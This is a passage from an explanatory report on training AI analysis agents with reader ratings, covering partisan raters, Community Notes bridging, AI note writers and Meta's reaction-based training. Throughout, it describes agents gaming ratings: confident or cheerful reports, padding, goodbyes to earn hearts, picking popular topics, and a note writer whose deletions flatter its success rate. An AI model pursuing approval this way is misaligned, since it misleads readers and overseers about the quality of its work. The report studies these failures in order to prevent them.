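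Everyone in these experiments saw the problem twice, and no group repeated it without help, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The remedy is easy enough to adopt anyway. The report template can require the agent to print the percentages a reader needs to compare, next to the raw counts.

The task comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, who used data on gun control. They reported that political bias was greatest among people who were best with numbers. If so, giving more weight to numerate readers would make ratings more partisan. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political issues. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited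 their side, but numerate people did better whichever side the result favoured. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, also found a general bias, but did not find that it was greater among numerate people.

The bias toward agreeable conclusions does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 participants interpreted tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever conclusion the results supported.

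Choosing better-informed readers would probably not remove the bias where it exists. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, asked Germans to judge factual claims about climate and migration. They found that ideological bias was distinct from education and political knowledge.

Disbelieving an unwelcome result can be reasonable. A reader with good reason to think cheaper fares help people find work should want strong evidence before giving up that view. The table experiments avoid this complication because participants say what the data show, but a thumbs-down on a real report could reflect prejudice, well-founded doubt or both.

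*Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that people were more inclined to believe statements that suited their politics, whether or not the statements were true. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that political agreement affects how sceptical people are, but has no statistically significant effect on how well they tell true headlines from false ones. If report readers behave similarly, they rate a report higher when they agree with its conclusion, but are no worse at comparing two reports that reach the same conclusion.

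### Two reports on bus fares

Suppose 80% of an agent's readers believe that cheaper bus fares raise employment, and 20% doubt it. The agent can cautiously report that it found no clear change and that the data cannot rule out a small rise or fall, or it can confidently claim that cheaper fares raise employment.

Suppose that, in the Bradley-Terry model, the sounder report gains 0.3 because readers notice some of its strengths, and the confident report gains 0.8 among believers and loses 0.8 among doubters. These values are invented. The effect of agreement is larger than that of any single feature in the data Sharma and colleagues analysed, but those data covered all kinds of requests, and agreement may matter more on a contested policy. The table shows the confident report's share of the votes.

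| Readers | If the cautious report is sounder | If the confident report is sounder |
|---|---|---|
| Believers (80%) | σ(0.8 − 0.3) = 62% | σ(0.8 + 0.3) = 75% |
| Doubters (20%) | σ(−0.8 − 0.3) = 25% | σ(−0.8 + 0.3) = 38% |
| Everyone | 55% | 68% |

The confident report gets more votes whether or not it is sound. Its margin is larger when it is sound, but an operator who sees only one result can't tell whether 55% is a low score for a sound report or a high score for a faulty one. Training on these votes would push the agent to write confident reports and to search for specifications that support them.

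A simple rule shows when this happens. Let p be the share of readers who hold the popular view, a the effect of agreement and q the effect of soundness. When a and q are small, a popular but faulty report wins if:

(2p − 1) × a > q

Agreement has to count for at least 1.7 times as much as soundness when 80% of readers are believers, but only 1.1 times as much when 95% are. When the audience is evenly divided, the effects of agreement cancel out, which is one reason it matters how an operator combines ratings from opposed readers.

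### Adjusting votes for style

Once an operator has estimated the effect of length on votes, it can remove that effect. Suppose a long report beats a shorter one in 60% of votes and has a one-unit advantage in length. A 60% share corresponds to a difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in the model. Subtracting 0.334, the estimated effect of one unit of length, leaves 0.071, which corresponds to 52% of votes, so length explains most of the report's lead. The operator can fit the reward model with a separate term for length and then leave that term out of the reward, so that the agent no longer gains from padding.

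Adjusting ratings for features such as length can change the results a great deal. When LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In Search Arena, adjusting for length and citations brought the models' scores closer together, especially among models from the same company.

The adjustment can also remove credit that a report deserves. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that may be both longer and better because it explains its reasoning. In a statistical report, a limitations section or a second analysis that tests the main finding also adds length. Miroyan and colleagues caution that answers with more citations may be more accurate or complete. An operator can reduce this problem by taking the length coefficient from the experiment described earlier, in which both versions contain the same analysis.

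Adjustment also works only for features that someone has thought to include. After adjusting for length and formatting, Arena added tone and emoji to its model, and the rankings shifted again. An agent that can no longer raise its ratings by writing longer reports may still raise them by sounding cheerful, so the operator needs to keep checking highly rated reports for new patterns.

### Why conclusions need a different approach

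Subtracting the effect of a popular conclusion, as with other features, may penalize a report for being correct. Suppose cheaper fares do raise employment, and the confident report is the sounder one in every pair the operator has collected. Readers choose it 68% of the time. A model with a term for popular conclusions but no independent measure of soundness would attribute the whole lead to popularity, so after the adjustment the sound report would do no better than the faulty one. If the operator subtracted too much, the agent would be rewarded for unpopular findings, which it could search for just as easily.

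An experiment can't isolate the effect of an agreeable conclusion as neatly as the effect of length. The operator can write one analysis at two lengths, but if it gives the same analysis two opposite conclusions, at least one version misreports the evidence. Gustafsson and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented data, and an operator could do the same with volunteers who know the data may not be real. But results on one subject might not apply to others. The effect of belief was 33 percentage points for one group of readers on prayer rooms, about nine across five American political issues, and undetectable for COVID-19.

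Operators can collect ratings in two ways that avoid bias toward agreeable conclusions, instead of correcting for it later. The first is to have readers rate a report's question, data and planned comparison before they see the result, though some may guess the result, and the plan may be too technical for lay readers to judge. The second is to compare only reports that reach the same conclusion with the same confidence, so that agreement gives neither an advantage. Readers could then help an agent learn which of two positive reports on bus fares explains its comparison better, but not whether the finding should have been positive. For that, the operator needs evidence from outside the ratings.

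## Combining ratings from readers who disagree

An average gives every vote the same weight, so a report that pleases the larger camp can outrank others even if the smaller camp finds it badly slanted. An alternative, which researchers call bridging, rewards content that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Its largest test so far is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI accounts have also been able to write notes, but which notes appear depends only on people's ratings.

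### A balanced score

Suppose 80% of raters are on one side of an issue and 20% are on the other. The table shows how many on each side approve of two notes.

| | Larger side (80%) | Smaller side (20%) | Plain average | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 25% | 81% | 60% |
| Note B | 70% | 66% | 69% | 68% |

The plain average for note A is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81%. The balanced score gives each side half the weight, so it is (95% + 25%)/2 = 60%. Note A scores higher than note B on the plain average but lower on the balanced score.

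Balancing also helps with the two bus-fare reports described earlier. When the cautious report was sounder, the confident one still won 55% of the votes, because believers in cheaper fares outnumbered doubters four to one. Balancing lowers the confident report's share to 44%, so the cautious report wins. When the confident report was sounder, it wins with a balanced share of 56%. Balancing therefore favors the sounder report in both cases, as an evenly divided audience would, but this works only if the two sides are about equally partisan. If doubters hardly minded the confident conclusion, the believers' enthusiasm would make the confident report win even when the cautious one was sounder.

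### How Community Notes scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm, which takes its name from the project's first title. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts each rating like this:

rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

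- The overall mean reflects how favourable ratings are in general.
- The rater's leniency is how much more generous this person is than other raters.
- The viewpoints are positions on a scale that the model works out from the ratings alone. People who rate the same notes alike get similar positions. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.
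- The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms do not explain. This is the number that decides whether X shows the note.

In the example, suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and the two sides have viewpoints of 1 and −1. Note A then has a helpfulness of 0.10 and a viewpoint of 0.35:

Larger side: 0.5 + 0 + 0.10 + (1 × 0.35) = 0.95

Smaller side: 0.5 + 0 + 0.10 + (−1 × 0.35) = 0.25

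Note B has a helpfulness of 0.18 and a viewpoint of only 0.02. In both cases, the helpfulness is the balanced score minus the overall mean, so B ranks higher.

The real algorithm estimates all the terms together, without starting from two known camps. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, which is five times heavier on the mean, leniency and helpfulness than on the viewpoints. If only one side has rated a note, its approval could be due to helpfulness or to a shared viewpoint, and the algorithm favours the shared viewpoint because it is penalised less. A note therefore needs approval from enough raters with varied viewpoints to get a high score.

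The real algorithm also doesn't guarantee each camp half the weight. In the example, zero on the viewpoint scale is halfway between the sides. The model would predict the ratings equally well with zero somewhere else, because moving it only shifts approval between the helpfulness and viewpoint terms. The penalties determine where zero falls, and a much larger camp can pull zero toward itself and get more than half the weight.

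In the 2022 version, X showed notes with a helpfulness of at least 0.40. Before the final calculation, the system gave each note a provisional verdict and dropped raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of those verdicts. This and a similar filter on note authors removed about half of all raters. These filters limit the influence of careless or malicious people, but they could exclude an expert who keeps noticing errors that everyone else misses. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists later additions, including separate models for topics and groups of raters, and a limit on how one-sided a note can be.

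Wojcik and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, compared bridging with ordinary voting in a survey experiment. People who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen only for winning at least 84% of votes, the reduction was 22%. The researchers used this survey to choose between several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a later survey the reduction was 26%, although that survey also included notes that scored too low for X to show.

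### Training AI writers on bridged ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using these ratings as a training signal, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Three of them work on Community Notes at X. A language model drafts a note, and a reward model trained on past ratings predicts how various types of rater would respond. The system combines those predictions to estimate the note's helpfulness score, which it uses as the reward. A draft that both sides would accept therefore earns a higher reward than one that would please one side and annoy the other.

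They name several risks:

- **Persuasive but inaccurate notes.** If ratings don't track accuracy perfectly, training may produce polished notes that win approval and are wrong. More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot.
- **Bland uniformity.** A writer that only maximises the predicted score would soon settle on a safe, inoffensive style. The proposal suggests also rewarding notes that try new framings or kinds of research.
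- **Overloaded raters.** AI accounts can write far more notes than volunteers can rate. Possible remedies include reusing approved notes on similar posts, and having two AI systems argue for and against a note so that raters can find its weaknesses faster.

They also worry that people will stop writing notes if AI accounts dominate.

Blandness could affect an analysis agent's findings as well as its style. Suppose a sound report concludes that cheaper fares clearly raised employment, and 90% of readers who believe this and 40% of those who doubt it approve of the report. A second report says only that the effects of fares are complex, and 70% of each group approves. The balanced scores are 65% and 70%, so the agent earns more for the vaguer report.

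An agent that picks its own questions could also avoid contested ones. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had shown 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 6.7% of those about immigration. An operator can remove the incentive to avoid contested questions by comparing only reports that answer the same question.

### What happened when AI accounts began writing notes

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study from June 2026, covers the seven months to March 2026.

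| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Shown, among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The share of visible notes written by AI accounts has grown quickly. In an early count reported by Columbia Journalism Review, eight of them wrote 5 to 10% of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator, a news outlet.

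These figures are good evidence that AI accounts can write notes that raters with opposing views accept. They are weaker evidence that AI notes are twice as good as human ones, because both success measures depend heavily on which notes they include.

The 88.8% leaves out most notes, because only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a verdict. The rest had too few ratings or triggered a filter that holds back notes with one-sided support. A note that one side liked and the other disliked may therefore drop out of the calculation instead of counting as a failure. R Street estimates that another 6,193 AI notes would have appeared if volunteers had fully rated 7,040 neglected ones, but this assumes that the neglected notes were as good as the rated ones. Volunteers can skip notes they don't find helpful, so the neglected ones may well be worse.

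The 18.0% depends on which notes the AI accounts submit. AI accounts can write only about posts they consider misleading, whereas 17.6% of human notes were on posts the writer had labelled "not misleading". They also have to pass automated quality checks before volunteers see their notes, and X lets them submit more notes a day if their earlier ones succeed.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) shows how selective an AI writer can be about its notes. It describes X's own AI writer, which was by far the largest by June 2026. The table shows what happened to the posts in the writer's biggest feed over four weeks.

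| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by a model that predicts which posts will get a successful note | 116,649 |
| Given a draft note | 76,787 |
| Given a note that passed the filters and went to raters | 8,981 |
| Given a note that raters approved | 946 |

About 10.5% of the posts with a submitted note got an approved one, but only 1.2% of the posts with a draft did. The writer also monitors early ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This removes many notes before raters can formally reject them, which lowers the rejection rate. An operator may well want an agent that withholds weak work, but the agent's success rate then depends on its filters as well as its writing.

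### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison by using AI and human notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, the opposite of what R Street found.

Timing explains much of this. AI accounts had to wait until enough users flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and got a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The penalty in the model keeps scores low when there are few ratings. When the researchers used only ratings from people who rated every note on a post, AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, at 0.21 against 0.18. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two tied in 71.0% of comparisons, the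 AI note won in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

The AI notes' advantage also varied with raters' political leanings. On the scale from 0 to 1, they scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among both centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. An operator who looked only at a combined score would not see that right-leaning raters scored the two kinds of notes almost equally.

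Nobody had trained this writer on Community Notes ratings. It used ordinary language models with instructions, including a request for sources from across the political spectrum. Good instructions may be enough to win approval from opposed raters. R Street could not find out which models most of the AI accounts used, so its figures don't show that training on ratings caused their success.

X's own writer is closer to the 2025 proposal. One of its two writing models had extra training based on what people had previously found helpful. In June 2026 the whole system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown. These results combine the effects of the training, the choice of posts, the filters and the deletions. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they can say little about which writing techniques work best.

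When both models produce a note that passes the filters, the system submits the specially trained model's note, and on a random 10% of posts it may submit the other model's too. Comparing the two notes on each of those posts would come much closer to isolating the effect of training. This comparison would still leave out drafts that the filters blocked, so the best test would also send some unfiltered drafts to a separate panel of raters.

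### Whether accepted notes are accurate

All of these figures measure acceptance. R Street, Miller and colleagues, and Li and Bakker did not have experts check whether the AI notes were true.

The closest substitute is the reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's experiment. Raters called the note incorrect in 24.0% of the below-"helpful" ratings of AI notes and 22.6% of those of human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They more often praised the AI notes' sources and less often called the notes argumentative or biased. The websites cited in AI notes also scored slightly higher on independent ratings, where those existed. Raters did not find the AI notes more accurate, so they seem to have approved of them for their better sources and more neutral tone, and perhaps for their length, since the AI notes were a third longer.

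More direct evidence comes from a 2024 study, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. People wrote those notes before AI accounts could take part, and the subject had plenty of authoritative sources, so the figure may not hold for writers trained to win approval. It is also weak evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because the notes that raters turned down may have been just as accurate.

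Raters can provide information that an accuracy check would miss. In R Street's data, raters said the note was not needed in half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. Some of these AI notes were accurate fact-checks of obvious jokes. A writer trained on ratings could learn when a correction is worth making.

### Errors that both sides share

Balancing removes the effect of the two groups' disagreements but not of the biases they share or the flaws that both overlook. Suppose the cautious bus-fare report is the sounder of the two, but the confident one has a long list of loosely related references that impresses both groups. If the references add 0.5 to the confident report's score with each group, it wins 73% of believers and 35% of doubters. Its balanced share rises from 44% to 54%, so it now wins despite being less sound. A formula for combining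 votes cannot fix this, because neither group's votes contain the information needed to correct the error.

Readers who disagree are most useful for catching errors that favour one side. If a report finds that a change in bus fares raised employment, doubters have a reason to look for other causes, and one of them may remember that a factory closed in the comparison neighbourhood. Believers have a reason to question a report that finds no effect, but neither side has any particular reason to check the standard errors.

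A short note also suits this kind of rating better than a report does. It usually makes one or two claims, which a rater can check against the source. A statistical report may contain dozens of claims, and one overall vote does not show which of them the two sides accept.

### Deciding which disagreements count

The operator has to decide which sides to balance, and politics may not be the only division that matters. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note a position on two scales instead of one. Adding the second scale reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third scale reduced it by only 0.3%. The first scale broadly matched the political divide between left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official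 statistics.

The second division strongly affects which notes X shows. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X showed 71.5% of the notes that divided raters least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second scale to the model would not by itself change these decisions, because the divisive notes had low helpfulness scores with or without it. But it would reveal that raters at one end of the scale had found those notes helpful.

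A report based on official employment figures could easily divide readers in this way. Left-wing and right-wing readers might give it equally high ratings on average, while readers who distrust the statistics agency reject it. The operator would then need to know whether those readers had found a fault in the data or would reject any report that used the agency's figures.

Giving both sides of every division equal weight doesn't solve the problem. If 2% of readers think the government invents its employment figures, a score that gave them half the weight would lower the ratings of almost every report that used those figures. The operator has to judge which disagreements are reasonable enough for both sides to count equally, and can't derive that judgement from the votes.

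### Using the method for reports

Community Notes can estimate people's viewpoints because they rate many notes. Andreou and Sirivianos included only raters with at least ten ratings and still had more than a million raters. Most readers of an analysis agent's reports may rate only one or two, which is too few to estimate their viewpoints. The operator can instead ask people a question before they read, such as whether they expect cheaper fares to raise employment, and use their answers to balance the ratings. The people who respond on each side may still not represent everyone on that side, so the earlier corrections for response bias apply within each group.

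The smaller group also makes the balanced score less precise. Suppose 64 believers and 16 doubters rate the bus-fare report, and each group approves of it at the same rate as note B. The typical error due to chance is about five points for the plain average and nearly seven for the balanced score. If the operator instead invites 40 readers from each side, the typical error in the balanced score falls to about five points.

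Repeated revision can spread ratings too thinly. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines notes that an AI system rewrote in response to raters' suggestions. The revisions earned higher helpfulness scores, but X showed only 1.8% of the versions of these notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median rewritten note had only five raters, and most people who rated a first version never rated the second. A report that changes after every few comments would have the same problem, so the operator should collect suggestions in batches and ask the same readers to rate each new version.

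Bridging works best for choosing how to present an analysis the operator has already frozen. The operator could ask equal numbers of believers and doubters which summaries describe the evidence fairly. If doubters object to "cheaper fares create jobs" but both groups accept "employment rose more where more people take the bus", the second is probably a better summary of the data.

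## Training on ratings and choosing their weight

An operator who trains on ratings must decide how much weight to give them relative to other goals, such as accuracy. The most detailed public example is the Meta chatbot mentioned earlier, which Han and colleagues trained partly on its users' Love reactions (heart emojis). The chatbot did not write statistical reports, but an analysis agent's operator would follow much the same steps.

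### How Meta trained on Love reactions

The researchers first looked for a reaction that was clearly positive or negative, common enough to train on, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They checked which reactions were correlated with new users returning in their second week. Users whose first-day rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs up. The researchers chose hearts, although users left them on only about 0.1% of messages. The link with returning is only a correlation, and people who liked the chatbot from the start may both leave more hearts and return more often.

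The researchers then trained a reward model on a million responses, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of the million would have had a heart, so the researchers raised the number to 100,000. A 0 could mean that the user disliked the response or moved on without rating it. On newer conversations, the reward model scored a response with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

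These labels came from separate conversations, so the reward model was never trained on two answers to the same question with different verdicts. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of published reports have the same limitation. In a side experiment on public data, training on separate verdicts instead of pairs reduced accuracy at choosing the better of two answers by only 3%. That is encouraging, but the separate verdicts came from people who had compared two answers, so they were probably cleaner than ordinary thumbs ratings.

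Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot itself. It wrote four answers to each prompt, and each update moved it towards the answer with the highest score. Three reward models scored the answers, each on its own set of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training also penalised all three versions for drifting far from the original model. After training, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

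| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 280 more per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats prompts as independent but one user can send many.

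Helpfulness fell as the weight rose, but safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights. If the helpfulness scores work like Bradley-Terry scores, a loss of 0.07 means the original version would win about 52% of comparisons, and a loss of 0.25 means about 56%.

Training on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful and taught it to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye on every turn when a user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Their answers did not get longer, probably because the researchers had made sure that the reward model's scores were almost unrelated to length.

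### What a correlation of 0.95 does and doesn't establish

Before this training, Han and colleagues tested the reward model on ten existing versions of the chatbot. They averaged each version's scores over the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the averages with the change in Love reactions when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95. An operator with such a reward model could predict how readers would react to a new agent before releasing it.

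But even accurately predicted reactions may not measure quality. The same reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. If readers rate cheerful reports highly, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will do the same, whether or not the reports' estimates are sound.

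If approval has no correlation with statistical quality across versions of an agent, then a score that correlates 0.95 with approval can correlate with quality by at most √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31. Making the score a better predictor of approval lowers this limit.

A correlation between averages is also weak evidence of how well the reward model judges individual drafts. Averaging over 10,000 prompts removes most of the noise, but in training the reward model has to choose among a few drafts for the same prompt. Some of its success on individual messages may come from recognising the kinds of conversation in which people leave hearts, and that doesn't help it choose between two answers in the same conversation.

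Higher reward-model scores don't always bring better reactions from users. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a live test in which training raised some of a recommendation system's reward-model scores, but changes in the main engagement measures were small and not statistically significant.

### How a weight changes the winner

Suppose an operator scores reports like this:

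reward = accuracy + w × approval

Report A scores 0.8 on accuracy and 0.5 on approval. Report B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, Report B has the higher total score when 0.6 + 0.9w is greater than 0.8 + 0.5w, which is when w exceeds 0.5.

| Weight on approval | Report A | Report B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.69 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | tie |
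| 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.23 | B |

The weight w sets how much accuracy the operator is willing to give up for reader approval. At w = 0.5, a gain of 0.2 in approval makes up for a loss of 0.1 in accuracy, and operators shouldn't build that trade into the reward unless they would make it openly.

A weight low enough to favor the more accurate report in one comparison may be too high in another. The ranking changes when w passes the gap in accuracy divided by the gap in approval. If A scores 0.70 on accuracy and B scores 0.68, with the same approval as before, B has the higher total score once w exceeds 0.05. Drafts of the same report will often be this close in accuracy.

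The weight has no effect when all the drafts being compared have the same accuracy score, which can happen if the accuracy check only records a pass or fail. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, four drafts scored 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. If those are approval scores and the accuracy scores are identical, the best draft gets an advantage of about 1.4 whether w is 0.5 or 0.01, because the weight multiplies both the draft's lead over the average and the standard deviation, and cancels out. Lowering the weight therefore doesn't stop the agent from learning to please readers in these cases.

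*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which trained an agent to search for medical information, reported a similar result. The reward included a small component for correct formatting. The format score rose steadily, while the correctness score went up and down without improving.

Operators usually set weights by hand. *O-Researcher* (2026), which trained an agent to write research reports, gave a weight of 0.6 to an AI judge's opinion of the report and 0.2 each to tool use and formatting. The judge scored comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well the report followed instructions, so even the largest component did not directly measure whether the report was correct.

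### Rewarding approval only when the analysis passes

An operator can instead count approval only for reports that pass an accuracy check. With a pass mark of 0.7, report A earns 0.8 + 0.5w and report B earns 0.6, so report A earns more at any weight.

This solved the problem in *QuarkMedSearch*, where correctness and formatting improved together when the agent earned the formatting reward only for correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and also recommends making the other rewards conditional on correctness. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule that would count Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test it.

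The accuracy check is difficult for an analysis agent because nobody knows in advance the answer to a question such as how much a fare cut changed employment, while some medical questions have known answers. An operator can still require that every number matches the code's output, that the log of specifications is complete, and that the agent followed its recorded plan. A report with an unfair comparison could pass all three tests, and readers' approval would still influence what the agent learns from the reports that pass.

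So the operator also needs to choose how much weight to give the ratings. Han and colleagues did this by training versions with different weights and comparing the results. An analysis agent's operator could do the same, have experts audit a sample of reports from each version, and reject any weight that increases the error rate.

### Reinforcement learning with a reward model

Meta has also trained a model on readers' clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that rewrites advertisers' text. Its training maximised:

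predicted appeal − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes it. Without the length term, training that reaches its optimum multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose an agent's reports all get the same reward, except that 1% use a trick that raises theirs by 1. The table shows how common the trick becomes.

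| β | Share of reports that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

A large β keeps rare tricks rare, but it slows useful changes just as much, because the penalty depends only on how much the model has changed.

In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, the new model raised the click rate by 6.7% compared with a model that had learned to imitate good advertisements. This is good evidence that training on readers' behaviour can change that behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the readers benefited. Jiang and colleagues note that even for advertisers, clicks are a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to train on.

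Reward models also go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in social chats. One reward model, trained on preferences collected up to September 2024, chose the preferred response in 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch of data, but in only 56 to 58% from the next three batches. An operator who keeps training against last year's reader ratings may be using a reward model that does little better than chance.

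### Fine-tuning on the best-rated outputs

A simpler method has the agent write several drafts, keeps the one that the reward model likes best, and trains the agent to imitate it. Nie and colleagues used this method for thumbs up and for predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation. They found both unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the reward model came to prefer long answers to questions.
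- Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common.
- Some kinds of conversation attracted far more positive reactions than others, so the reward model could do well by recognising the kind of conversation.
- The reward model gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed earlier.

The third bias would matter for an analysis agent that chooses its own questions. If reports on parks get more thumbs up than reports on taxes, a reward model can predict ratings well from the topic alone, and the agent can raise its score by writing about parks.

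Nie and colleagues also changed their checks after version 12 of their model failed. A reward model based on users' conversations scored that version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, while one based on internal testers' conversations did so in only 43.7%. With real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. An analysis agent's operator could similarly train a second reward model on a separate group of readers and stop when the two models' scores diverge.

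Han and colleagues used Love reactions as a direct reward and got most of what they wanted at a weight of 0.1. The two teams worked with different products and signals, so their accounts aren't a controlled comparison. Still, using ratings only to rank drafts, as the later team did, is the more cautious approach for an agent whose errors readers can't see.

Imitating the best draft limits how fast a rare trick can spread. If 1% of drafts use a trick that always wins, about 3.9% of groups of four drafts contain at least one that uses it. An agent that imitated the winners perfectly would use the trick about 3.9% of the time after one round, 15% after two, 47% after three and 92% after four. This gives the operator a chance to notice the trick between rounds, but only if they read the winning drafts each time.

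### Learning directly from thumbs

Some methods do without a reward model. *KTO* (2024) learns from individual outputs that people have marked as good or bad. *SLIME* (2026) gives its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, in a form that translates to thumbs like this:

loss for a thumbs-up = λ₁ × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

loss for a thumbs-down = λ₂ × σ(β(r − z))

Here r is the logarithm of the new model's probability of writing that report divided by the original model's, and z is a reference level. Training raises r for reports with a thumbs-up and lowers it for those with a thumbs-down. The λ values can balance unequal numbers of votes. With 240 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, setting λ₂ to six times λ₁ gives each group the same total weight. This weighting does not correct for dissatisfied readers who never voted.

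Both formulas flatten when r is far from z, so examples that are hard to learn have little influence. According to *KTO*, this helps the method ignore noise. It could also lead the agent to ignore a rare but correct objection. When people disagree about two outputs, the method favours the one the majority prefers, so an operator who wants a balanced score from opposed readers has to build that balance into the labels. The operator can also relabel a popular report as bad if it fails an audit.

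An operator with enough traffic can use live reactions as the reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe this method for a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion is worth making when:

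0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) > 0, or p > 25%

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Staying silent is sensible for code suggestions, but an analysis agent with the same reward would learn to publish only findings that readers are likely to approve of.

Direct learning also avoids the errors of a reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compared the two approaches in live tests of a video recommendation system. Training on users' actual behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. But direct learning needs fresh reactions after each update. The code tool handles over 400 million requests a day, and its team can release a new version and collect the next batch of data within two hours. An agent that publishes 1,000 reports can't do that, however many people rate each one.

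If readers can ask an agent questions about a report, their messages are another source of feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes learning from users' follow-up messages without ratings.

### One rating for hundreds of steps

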